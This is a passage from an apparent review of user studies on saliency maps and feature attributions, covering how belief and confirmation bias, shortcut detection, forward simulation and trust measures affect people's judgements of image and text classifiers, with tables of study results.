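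*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of explanations for language models, used saliency maps generated with Integrated Gradients and a version of LRP. When the researchers looked through the maps before the study, they too considered a map good if it highlighted the words they would have highlighted, and were disappointed if it did not. Their participants rated maps made by people above those made with Integrated Gradients, but only when the answer was correct. A map made by a person contains no information about the model's computation, so these ratings can't have tracked faithfulness. The researchers call the effect "explanation confirmation bias", but it also fits the description of substitution, in which people replace a hard question, such as whether the map describes the model, with an easier one, such as whether they would have marked the same words.

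### Judging an explanation by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, suspected that belief bias affected the tests researchers use to evaluate explanations. In one such test, forward simulation, people predict a model's output. If the model is usually right, they can do well by giving the right answer themselves and ignoring the explanation.

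The study therefore included a model that answered questions about a passage in a way no sensible reader would, by selecting the first occurrence of the question's last word. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded". The other model was trained normally. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 123 people predicted the models' answers and saw the actual answer after each question. Some saw the ten words with the highest attribution scores highlighted, and others saw no highlights. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer, followed by the percentage that matched the true answer.

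| Model and passages | No highlights | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-word model | 16 / 48 | 69 / 6 | 58 / 22 |
| Normal model | 45 / 46 | 79 / 81 | 84 / 88 |
| Normal model, with misleading sentences added | 38 / 48 | 49 / 60 | 52 / 35 |

When people predicted the last-word model's answers without highlights, they kept giving the true answer and never worked out the model's simple rule. With highlights, most of their predictions matched the model's answers. The normal model was harder to predict on the misleading sentences, which were designed to fool models but not people. On these sentences, the predictions of people who saw gradient highlights matched the true answer more often than the model's answer.

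González and colleagues interpret the results without highlights as belief bias. But people without highlights found the true answer less than half the time even for the normal model, so the task was difficult or many of them made little effort. The highlights may also have helped by marking the answer. If the ten coloured words include it, a participant can select it without learning anything about how the model reasons.

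In a second experiment, 48 people saw the highlights of two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. When one of the two was the last-word model, they chose correctly 89% of the time with the gradient and 95% with Integrated Gradients. The researchers then replaced it with an ordinary model that was clearly weaker than the best one but still behaved roughly as people would expect. Accuracy dropped slightly to 85% with the gradient, but fell to 52% with Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing.

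González and colleagues conclude that the easy comparison had let people rely on their beliefs. In the harder comparison, half of the comments on Integrated Gradients were complaints about irrelevant highlights, compared with about 15% for the gradient. The researchers point out that those highlights may have been more faithful. A method could therefore score well on a test that uses only a good model and an absurd one because its highlights look sensible.

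### Looking for support

Confirmation bias leads people who already have a hypothesis to look for cases that support it, or to stop looking once they find some. This is easy to do with highlights, because a developer chooses which images to open and when to stop.

Balayn et al. (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners look for faults in a classifier for ten species of bird. Each had an hour to use an interface with saliency maps, lists of features that the model used, and measures of its performance. The researchers had planted the faults by choosing which images to train the model on. For example, every training image of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, and no image of another species did.

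One participant looked at a few images and decided that the model relied too heavily on colour for most species. They then opened images of other species and took these as confirmation. The conclusion had some basis, since the model had learned to identify monk parakeets by their green colour alone. The participant's bias was to settle for this vague diagnosis without working out which colours and species were affected or looking for other faults.

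The paper explicitly attributes confirmation bias only to this participant, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. But some other participants also formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images, did not check it, and proposed the wrong repair. Participants also tended to assume that the highlights on correctly classified images showed relevant features, and then dismissed the features highlighted on misclassified images as irrelevant. That is closer to belief bias, because they judged the highlights by whether the model's answer was correct.

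All 18 participants in Balayn et al.'s study had experience with machine learning, but only two asked how the software computed the saliency maps, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might contain noise. Balayn et al. recommend that such software warn users about common misinterpretations. During the study, a warning not to assume that correct predictions rely on relevant features led participants to reconsider.

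### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't contain

Readers can also go wrong without favouring any hypothesis, by assuming that an explanation covers more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, with 200 participants and four kinds of explanation: the structure of the model, a plot of its decision boundaries, a list of feature importances, and counterfactuals, which give the smallest change to the input that would lead to a better outcome. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it left open. A counterfactual might show, for instance, that a higher income would get an applicant a loan, but not how important income was to the decision.

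Feature importance and the plots were the easiest explanations to understand, but they also misled people most about questions they didn't answer. People who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who realised the explanation did not settle the question. Asking users whether an explanation is clear would therefore not reveal this kind of error, and might favour the explanations that cause it.

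Xuan and colleagues explained logistic regression and decision tree models, which are simple enough that the explanations were certain to be faithful, so the errors must have come from the readers. They did not test highlights on pixels or words, but the parallel is easy to draw, since a beak highlighted in red doesn't show whether the model uses beaks in other photographs or would change its answer without this beak. They also mention work by Chromik and colleagues, who found that people drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions.

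*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a recent model of how people use attributions, has the same limitation. In the study, 20 students thought aloud while predicting a classifier's output. When the display showed which label each feature supported, every student who saw it added up the bars, often counting only the largest. When it showed importance without direction, the students' strategies varied. One student decided that the label is 1 if vinegar taint is more important than alcohol, a rule based only on the importance scores. This is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value.

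Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer simulation in which a person compares the current case with remembered ones. The influence of a remembered case is

S = exp(−αd + A), with A = −λ ln(Δt)

where d is the distance between the two cases, α is how sharply the person distinguishes them, Δt is the time since the person saw the earlier case, and λ is the rate of forgetting. The simulation matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning models trained to imitate them.

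In *CoAX*, Rawshan and colleagues used three tables, on wine quality, forest cover and income, with five named features each, rather than raw inputs. They also chose subjects that participants would know little about, to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. That makes sense for studying how people combine scores, but it leaves out working out what is highlighted and having expectations about it, which matter most when the highlight is on a red beak. *CoAX* therefore neither supports nor contradicts Yang and colleagues' theory that readers compare a map with their own expectations instead of with earlier cases.

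### How prior knowledge exposes a wrong cue

Readers still need their expectations to notice when a highlight is suspicious. Someone who didn't know what a woodpecker is would have no reason to be suspicious of a highlighted cactus.

In a frequently cited example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that participants said whether they trusted the model before and after seeing explanations of its predictions, and that the explanations reduced their trust, as intended. The paper adds that this was a very simple case with an obvious bias.

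Five of Balayn et al.'s participants used their background knowledge in the same way on a more complex model. They quickly picked out "cactus" and "water" as strange reasons for identifying a bird. However, they found these words in a list covering the whole dataset. Crowdworkers had already looked at the saliency maps and named what was highlighted, so the participants didn't have to interpret a red patch themselves. Several participants said they knew too little about birds to get much out of the maps.

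Yang and colleagues' results also support this case. Their maps helped people notice the model's mistakes, according to the theory because the highlights fell where people would not have put them. People were slightly less accurate with the maps when the model was right, since a correct answer can also come with a strange map. A strange cue can also be a reasonable one. Balayn et al. call the relevance of the cactus ambiguous, and a birdwatcher in the Arizona desert might well take a cactus as a hint.

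Prior knowledge helps much less when a bad cue is in the expected place, as the green of the monk parakeets was. Such faults are easy to miss when the predictions are correct, and Balayn et al. report that participants often forgot that a class with high accuracy could depend on the wrong features. A 2020 study by Adebayo et al. tested attribution methods on models with deliberate faults. According to a published NeurIPS review of the study, people judged the models mainly by their wrong predictions and paid less attention to unexpected explanations. A strange highlight beside a correct label might therefore not have worried them.

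## What readers learn about a model from highlights

A reader who sees a bird's beak highlighted may conclude that the model recognised the beak, but this can be wrong. Some researchers check such conclusions by building a model that relies on known features and asking people to identify them. Others ask people to predict the model's output on new inputs, a method called forward simulation. Highlights have helped in some of these experiments and not in others, and the difference seems to depend largely on what the reader has to work out.

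### Picture or caption

Kim and colleagues trained four image classifiers on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written at the bottom. The captions always named the object for one classifier, but some or all of them were random words for the others. Each classifier could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. To find out which, they tested the classifiers on photographs without captions. Accuracy on taxis stayed high for all four, so they concluded that all four had relied on the object to identify taxis.

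Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at saliency maps from two of the classifiers, one trained with correct captions and one with random captions. The maps came from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. In each task, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated from 1 to 10 how important the object and the caption each were to the model.

Workers who saw the maps correctly identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For the taxis, workers who saw maps from the classifier trained on correct captions thought the caption mattered more. Those who saw maps from the classifier trained on random captions noticed no difference between the two cues, although a random word gives no information about the object and learning it would not have helped the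 classifier.

The readers may not be to blame for this. Clark and colleagues found that maps highlight a watermark whether or not the model has learned it as a shortcut, and a line of text stands out much as a watermark does. Whenever one of the two attribution methods conveyed the right cue, the other did not, so their maps must have differed. The task is also hard to do by eye, because readers have to compare the colour spread over a whole taxi with the colour on a few letters.

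The correct answers are also only approximate, because a classifier that can recognise a taxi from either the caption or the rest of the image would stay accurate without the caption but might still use it when it is present. Kim and colleagues' own method, which scores whole concepts instead of pixels, closely matched the accuracy tests.

### Cats, horses and the network's mistakes

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs and the network's output for each: six correct detections, three animals it had missed and three false detections. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for the 12 examples. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, so no map could reveal the answer.

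Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without, a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.045). Showing the network's classification scores had no significant effect. Both groups would have done better by answering "yes" every time, which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 photographs. Instead, participants seem to have expected the network to be right, predicting a correct output in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in only 42.9%.

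The published figures suggest that the maps helped participants almost only when the network was wrong. When the network missed an animal, participants with maps were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36.7% for all participants. If the two groups were the same size, those without maps must have scored about 30%. For false detections, participants scored 49.2% with maps and about 45% without. For correct detections, both groups scored about 79%. This fits the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which maps helped people notice a model's errors. But the 2020 paper draws no conclusion from the breakdown, because the order of the photographs was not fully balanced and they included no case in which the network correctly reported no animal.

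Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, made up 83.9% of those listed by participants who saw maps and 54.6% of those listed by participants who did not. For horses, participants who saw maps more often mentioned legs, tail and belly, while the others more often mentioned colour and background.

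Some properties of a photograph, such as contrast and lighting, belong to the whole image, so no single pixel can represent them. A network may well depend on them anyway. According to the paper, maps might lead people to give such properties too little weight. The experiment can't show whether giving them little weight was a mistake here, because nobody tested how much this network depended on them.

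Noticing the right feature was not enough to predict the output either. A participant who learned from the maps that the network responds to horses' legs still had to judge whether it would respond to legs seen from another angle, and whether they would raise the score enough for a detection. The maps for missed animals were the least informative, since they usually highlighted very little and a map can't show what evidence for "horse" was missing.

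### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran three larger experiments with 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. They did this three times, with different photographs each time. Some saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. This avoids a weakness of the experiment by González and colleagues, in which the highlights may have marked the answer people had to give.

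One group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas of the image and did not depend on the model. If these had helped as much as real maps, the benefit of real maps could have come from people looking at the photographs more carefully.

The experiments used three different models:

- The first told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass, as in the well-known example by Ribeiro and colleagues.
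- The second sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the wolf and fox experiments, the model had misclassified half of the photographs, so participants couldn't do well just by naming the animal. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of the three tests.

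| Maps seen while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for wolves and huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map for leaves. No method helped for foxes.

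The best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM did best on wolves and huskies, where the evidence covered a large area of background, but had no significant effect on leaves. The plain gradient showed the opposite pattern. This may be because Grad-CAM's broad blobs mark a snowy background well but cannot pick out the veins of a leaf.

Colin and colleagues explain the failure on foxes by saying that a map shows people where to look but not what the model responds to there. In the first experiment, knowing where to look was nearly enough, because the animal and the snow are in different places and everyone can recognise snow. In the second, people who knew which part of a leaf to look at could compare the two families and find the difference. But if a map highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the model responds to their width or to how pointed they are. The researchers expected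 this to matter most when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike.

The researchers tested this explanation against two others. The first was that the maps for foxes were less faithful. They measured faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the model's score fell, and found nothing unusual about the foxes. In the other two experiments, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. The second explanation was that the maps for foxes were too complicated. The researchers estimated complexity from how well each map could be compressed, and it did not explain the failure either.

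They then compared the regions each method highlighted in the two classes, using a measure that approximates how similar people find two images. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike, and for foxes the regions were highly similar with every method.

This is a correlation across three tasks that also differ in other ways. The wolf model had a simple rule that participants could discover from 15 examples, while a classifier that keeps confusing two kinds of fox may not have one. An experiment that varied only the similarity of the classes would be a better test. Still, the explanation is consistent with the argument that a highlighted region does not identify a concept, and it accounts for why the same six methods helped with two models and failed with the third.

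In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people couldn't tell from the maps whether the taxi or its caption mattered to the model, even though the two were in different places. For readers to tell which cue a model uses, the cues have to be in different places and the map also has to leave the unused one dark.

### Testing models for sale

Forward simulation requires fairly detailed knowledge of a model, but someone deciding whether to use a model may only need to know that something is wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), with 54 people acting as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely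 not") to 5 ("definitely").

One model was sound. The other four each had a fault:

- It had learned to rely on the background.
- Some of its training images had the wrong labels.
- Its top layer had random weights.
- It received photographs of breeds it had never been trained on.

Testers rejected the models with the last three faults, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. For the model trained on wrong labels, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1 for the three attribution methods.

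The model that relied on the background is the most relevant case, because most testers did refer to the highlights when judging it. They said the maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. But testers were less decisive about this model than about the other faulty ones, and some still recommended it. Its median ratings were 2 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Testers who saw Integrated Gradients therefore gave both models the same median rating.

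A test without people suggests that the maps were not the main problem. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds pasted in front of a sky and dogs pasted in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified photographs of empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds, and the maps correctly highlighted them. The researchers conclude that even when an attribution method can reveal a shortcut, the people who use it may not make reliable decisions.

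The maps contained little that could help readers detect wrong labels. The researchers compared maps of the same training image from a network that had learned the correct label and one that had learned a wrong label. The two maps looked much alike with every method.

The main results compare attribution methods with each other, so they can't show how testers would have rated these models without maps. Predictions about dogs are also easy to check. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a field they know nothing about.

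### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a group without explanations and examined whether it helps to know what to look for. It describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

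The researchers planted three such shortcuts in training images: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the class linked with that shortcut. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to that class, they called it faulty. If it did so for fewer than 10% of the images with each of the three shortcuts, they called it sound.

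In the user study, 200 people rated models that classify dog breeds, using the same five-point scale as before. Half of the conditions warned people about possible shortcuts. The study included SmoothGrad, concept activation (which scores concepts that the user chooses), a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
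|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people rejected the faulty model, and only those who had been warned and saw concept scores did. The table also shows that without an explanation, people were at least as willing to recommend the faulty model as the sound one. With SmoothGrad, they rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they had been warned. That rating was 3, the middle of the scale, so the maps seem to have made people doubt the faulty model without convincing them to reject it.

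The researchers also compared the maps directly, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. They first gave the networks images with the tag and compared each map with an ideal map that marks the tag and nothing else. Only a faulty network's map should match the ideal closely.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty | Hand X-rays, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
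|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the X-rays, the faulty network's maps were closer to the ideal, as they should be. For the dogs, the two networks' maps were almost equally close, and with the gradient, the sound network's maps looked more like maps of the tag than the faulty network's did. Some of the similarity may come from dark areas that the maps share. But the result agrees with the watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues, and it means an engineer who suspects the tag could easily wrongly conclude that a sound model relies on it.

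An engineer who doesn't suspect a fault will see the tag highlighted only if she opens an image that contains it and asks for the scores of the class linked to it. She may only look at images without tags. On such images, the maps of the faulty and sound networks differed with every method except Guided Backpropagation, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which are low by the researchers' rule of thumb. Guided Backpropagation produced more similar maps. But the engineer has only one network, and she can't tell from its maps that a sound network's would look different.

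The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. Even a highlight correctly placed on the background wouldn't show the engineer that the blur matters and not the scenery.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations "May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". It proposes a score for how well any type of explanation detects a shortcut that is not known in advance. A high score would show that the explanations contain the necessary information, but not that a person looking at them would notice it. In the 2020 study, people hesitated even when the maps emphasised the right area.

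### Highlighted words

In text, a shortcut can be a word that anyone can read, which should make the reader's task easier. Highlights did help people predict the output of the last-word model of González and colleagues, but perhaps only because they marked the answers.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* summarises several earlier studies of text. In one by Ribeiro and colleagues, people compared two text classifiers, and the explanations seemed to help them reject the one that had better test accuracy but would not work well on new kinds of text. In another, people improved a classifier by removing words that it shouldn't rely on. Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so people might have done as well by just reading the texts.

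Springer and Whittaker studied a system that judged how positive or negative people's accounts of their own experiences were, and that highlighted words to explain its judgements. Users had expected the system to consider the context of what they wrote, and were disappointed to learn from the highlights that it only added up weights for single words. Feng and colleagues criticised heatmaps over words for suggesting this kind of calculation, which most neural networks don't perform. The suggestion was correct for this simple system, but the same display could mislead people about a modern language model.

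Lai and Tan asked participants whether reviews were deceptive, rather than asking them about the model. Highlighted words alone improved their judgements slightly, while showing them the model's predicted label improved them much more. An accurate model's label gives people an answer they can adopt, without having to decide for themselves whether a highlighted phrase is evidence of deception.

### Sixty-eight studies of images

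The distinction between questions about the model and questions about the input also explains many of the conflicting results for images. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications, based on a literature search in February 2024. All the studies measured how well people performed a task with saliency maps, not whether they liked the maps.

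Forty-seven of the studies allowed a comparison between showing an explanation and showing none. Of these, 55.3% found benefits, 29.8% found harms and 70.2% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes, for example a benefit when the model is wrong and no effect when it is right.

Müller warns against overinterpreting the percentages, because they show only that an outcome occurred somewhere in a study, not how large or consistent it was. They don't mean that maps have a 55% chance of helping, or that maps help more than they harm. Grad-CAM raised the share of correct predictions by 21 percentage points in the last test of the wolf experiment, and LRP raised it by less than six points in the experiment with cats and horses, but each counts as one study with a benefit. A study that found a benefit overall and harm in a single condition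 counts equally in both categories.

The review included studies regardless of their quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Some findings of "no effect" may therefore come from studies that were too small to detect one. Classifying the studies also involves judgement. Müller counts both studies by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence that maps help people detect bias, although the researchers considered the maps of limited value.

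The results are clearer when grouped by task. In tasks about the model, people predicted its output, looked for its faults or decided whether to recommend it. In tasks about the image, they classified it themselves with the model's help.

| What people had to do | Effect of saliency maps compared with no maps |
|---|---|
| Detect a bias or fault in the model | Mostly helpful |
| Learn how a model successfully tells similar classes apart | Helpful in two publications |
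| Understand why a model confuses similar classes | Not helpful, sometimes harmful |
| Understand which parts of an image affect the model | Mixed |
| Classify everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classify difficult images, such as medical scans | Usually no benefit |
| Learn a visual category, with maps as feedback during training | Helpful |

According to Müller, maps help when a task depends on knowing where something is. In a study by Chu and colleagues, people had to estimate the age of a face. They already knew where the face was, and their difficulty was judging age from wrinkles. Maps did not help them, and distorted maps did not affect their accuracy either. By contrast, people learning to tell two bird species apart may not know which part of the bird to look at. If maps highlight that part during training, they do better on later tests without maps, as people did with the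 leaves.

In tasks about the model, maps helped more often when the model's prediction was wrong. A highlight in a strange place can reveal that the model made a mistake on an image that people find easy. In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the model was right, since otherwise they don't direct people to useful evidence.

Some rows of the table rest on little evidence. The two publications on learning a model's strategy, one of them by Colin and colleagues, share several researchers, and both used the leaf task. Even the result in the most favourable row depends on the attribution method. In a study by Achtibat and colleagues, people had to say whether a model relied on an artefact in the image. Grad-CAM helped them, but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than chance, much like the workers who judged the taxis and captions.

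The distinction between the two kinds of task is also unclear. Müller describes two experiments with nearly the same structure. In one, people decided whether part of an image matched a word, and in the other, they decided whether to accept a model's label for an image. The review classifies the first as a task about the image and the second as a task about the model.

About 63% of the reviewed studies used versions of ResNet or VGG, network designs from the mid-2010s. At least 62% tested laypeople, and only 6% tested AI experts, who are the most likely to use maps to debug a model. In the 2025 experiment by Labarta and colleagues, which came after Müller's search, participants did about as well as guessing. That result gives no reason to expect better from newer studies of similar people. However, the experiment was designed to compare colour scales, so it can't show whether participants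 would have done worse without the maps.

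## Trust, agreement and decision errors

Outside experiments, most people who see a highlight are using the model's answer to help make a decision, such as whether a patient's retina shows signs of disease, rather than trying to predict the model's next output. A common argument for showing them highlights is that this calibrates trust, meaning that people will accept the model's answer more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. To test this, researchers have to measure separately how much people say they trust the model, how often they agree with it, and how often their own decisions are correct.

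### How agreement can rise while accuracy stays flat

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with a model's advice. They treat trust as an attitude, measured with questionnaires, and reliance as behaviour, observed when people accept or reject advice. One can exist without the other. A nurse may distrust a system that her hospital requires her to use, and a doctor may trust a system only because its answers match his own.

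The invented counts below show why the measurements have to be separate. A model sorts 100 scans into "disease" and "no disease" and gets 80 right. One group of doctors sees only the model's answers, and another also sees highlights.

| | Answers only | Answers and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 8 | 14 |
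| Agreement with the model (out of 100) | 78 | 90 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 82 |

With only two possible answers, a doctor who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. Both groups therefore made 82 correct decisions (70 + 12 in the first and 76 + 6 in the second). The highlights raised trust and agreement, but half of the additional agreement was with the model's mistakes. Overreliance, or accepting a wrong answer, rose from 8 cases to 14, while under-reliance, or rejecting a right answer, fell from 10 to 4.

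Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that people accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that they accept. For a decision between two options,

agreement = pa + (1 − p)b

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If highlights raise a by Δa and b by Δb, accuracy changes by pΔa − (1 − p)Δb. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.075 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same changes would raise accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points. When a model is very accurate, an explanation that makes people agree with the model more often will tend to look helpful.

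*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the earlier evidence for explanations came from studies in which the model alone was more accurate than people with its help. In Lai and Tan's work on deceptive reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore look for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone.

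Agreement is also a weak measure because a person may agree with the model without having been influenced by it. Researchers can detect this by recording each person's decision before and after the advice. They then count how often people who were wrong switched to the model's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the model was wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used at least two steps of this kind.

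When there are more than two options, people can reject a model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical task with 1,000 possible labels and a model that is right 10% of the time. Two users, Avery and Blake, can always tell whether the model is right, and they solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. They rely on the model equally well, so the difference in their accuracy comes only from their own skill.

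Fok and Weld also object to calling reliance inappropriate just because a decision turned out badly. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a model that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They prefer to judge reliance by whether the person follows their own judgment or the model's, whichever is more likely to be right. This standard is fairer, but it requires estimating how accurate the person and the model are.

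### Trust ratings and three ways of training

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three networks. The first network was trained normally. The second had adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail, and the third had adversarial training plus a filter that blurs some of its internal feature maps. Each student saw 20 small images of clothing, animals and vehicles with a map from each network, without knowing which network had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification.

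| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, animals and vehicles | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, altered animals and vehicles | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Faithfulness, animals and vehicles (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

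The students trusted the ordinary network least, although it made about half as many mistakes on unaltered images as the other two. Someone who followed these ratings would have chosen a worse network for sorting unaltered photographs. The ratings would have led to a better choice for images altered by an attacker, on which the ordinary network was almost useless, but the students could not tell from a map which situation they were in.

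The faithfulness row comes from a pixel-deletion test like the one Colin and colleagues used. The differences are small, and on the clothing images the gradient scores were nearly the same for all three networks (0.22, 0.21 and 0.23). The students' comments suggest that the higher ratings reflected plausibility rather than faithfulness. They described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object better. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the blurred network's map as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from adversarial training alone, and 15% chose the ordinary network's.

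The ratings are good evidence that a change in training makes gradient maps more convincing to people who know the field. But they are averages over all the images, so they can't show whether the students trusted correct classifications more than incorrect ones. The students also didn't have to accept or reject any classifications. Even the highest trust rating was only slightly above the middle of the scale, which isn't enough to predict what a student would have done with a doubtful classification.

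### Convincing maps of wrong predictions

A more direct test is to show people right and wrong predictions and ask which ones they believe. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, did this in 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two of the four kinds of explanation they tested were heatmaps, from Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmap is part of how it computes the prediction.

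In one task, participants saw a photograph and a heatmap for the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the predicted label so that participants would use the heatmap and not their own knowledge.

| Heatmap and images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, bird species | 75.6% | 57.6% |
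| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

For Grad-CAM on bird images, participants would distinguish right predictions from wrong ones with 52.6% accuracy if the two were equally common. They believed most predictions, and the maps barely helped them tell which were right.

Kim, Meister and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias caused by explanations. The data don't fully support this, because the study compared participants with chance and had no group without maps. People who tend to answer "correct" whatever they see would produce the same pattern. The researchers left out a group without maps because, without labels, its members would have had no relevant information. The experiment shows that participants were poor at using the maps to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but not how much the maps raised their belief in either.

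In another task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four candidate classes, and chose the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. They also guessed which class the model had predicted, and were right 53.6% of the time even when the model was wrong. The heatmaps therefore contained some information about the model's preference but almost none about the true species, which is the information someone needs to decide whether to overrule the model.

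*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* gets unreliable answers because it asks people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which they understand differently. This criticism mainly concerns the other explanations in *HIVE*, which compare parts of an image with parts of training images. It applies less to the task with four heatmaps, where participants only had to choose one.

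Participants still valued explanations after a task in which the explanations had done little to reveal mistakes. Across all the studies, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

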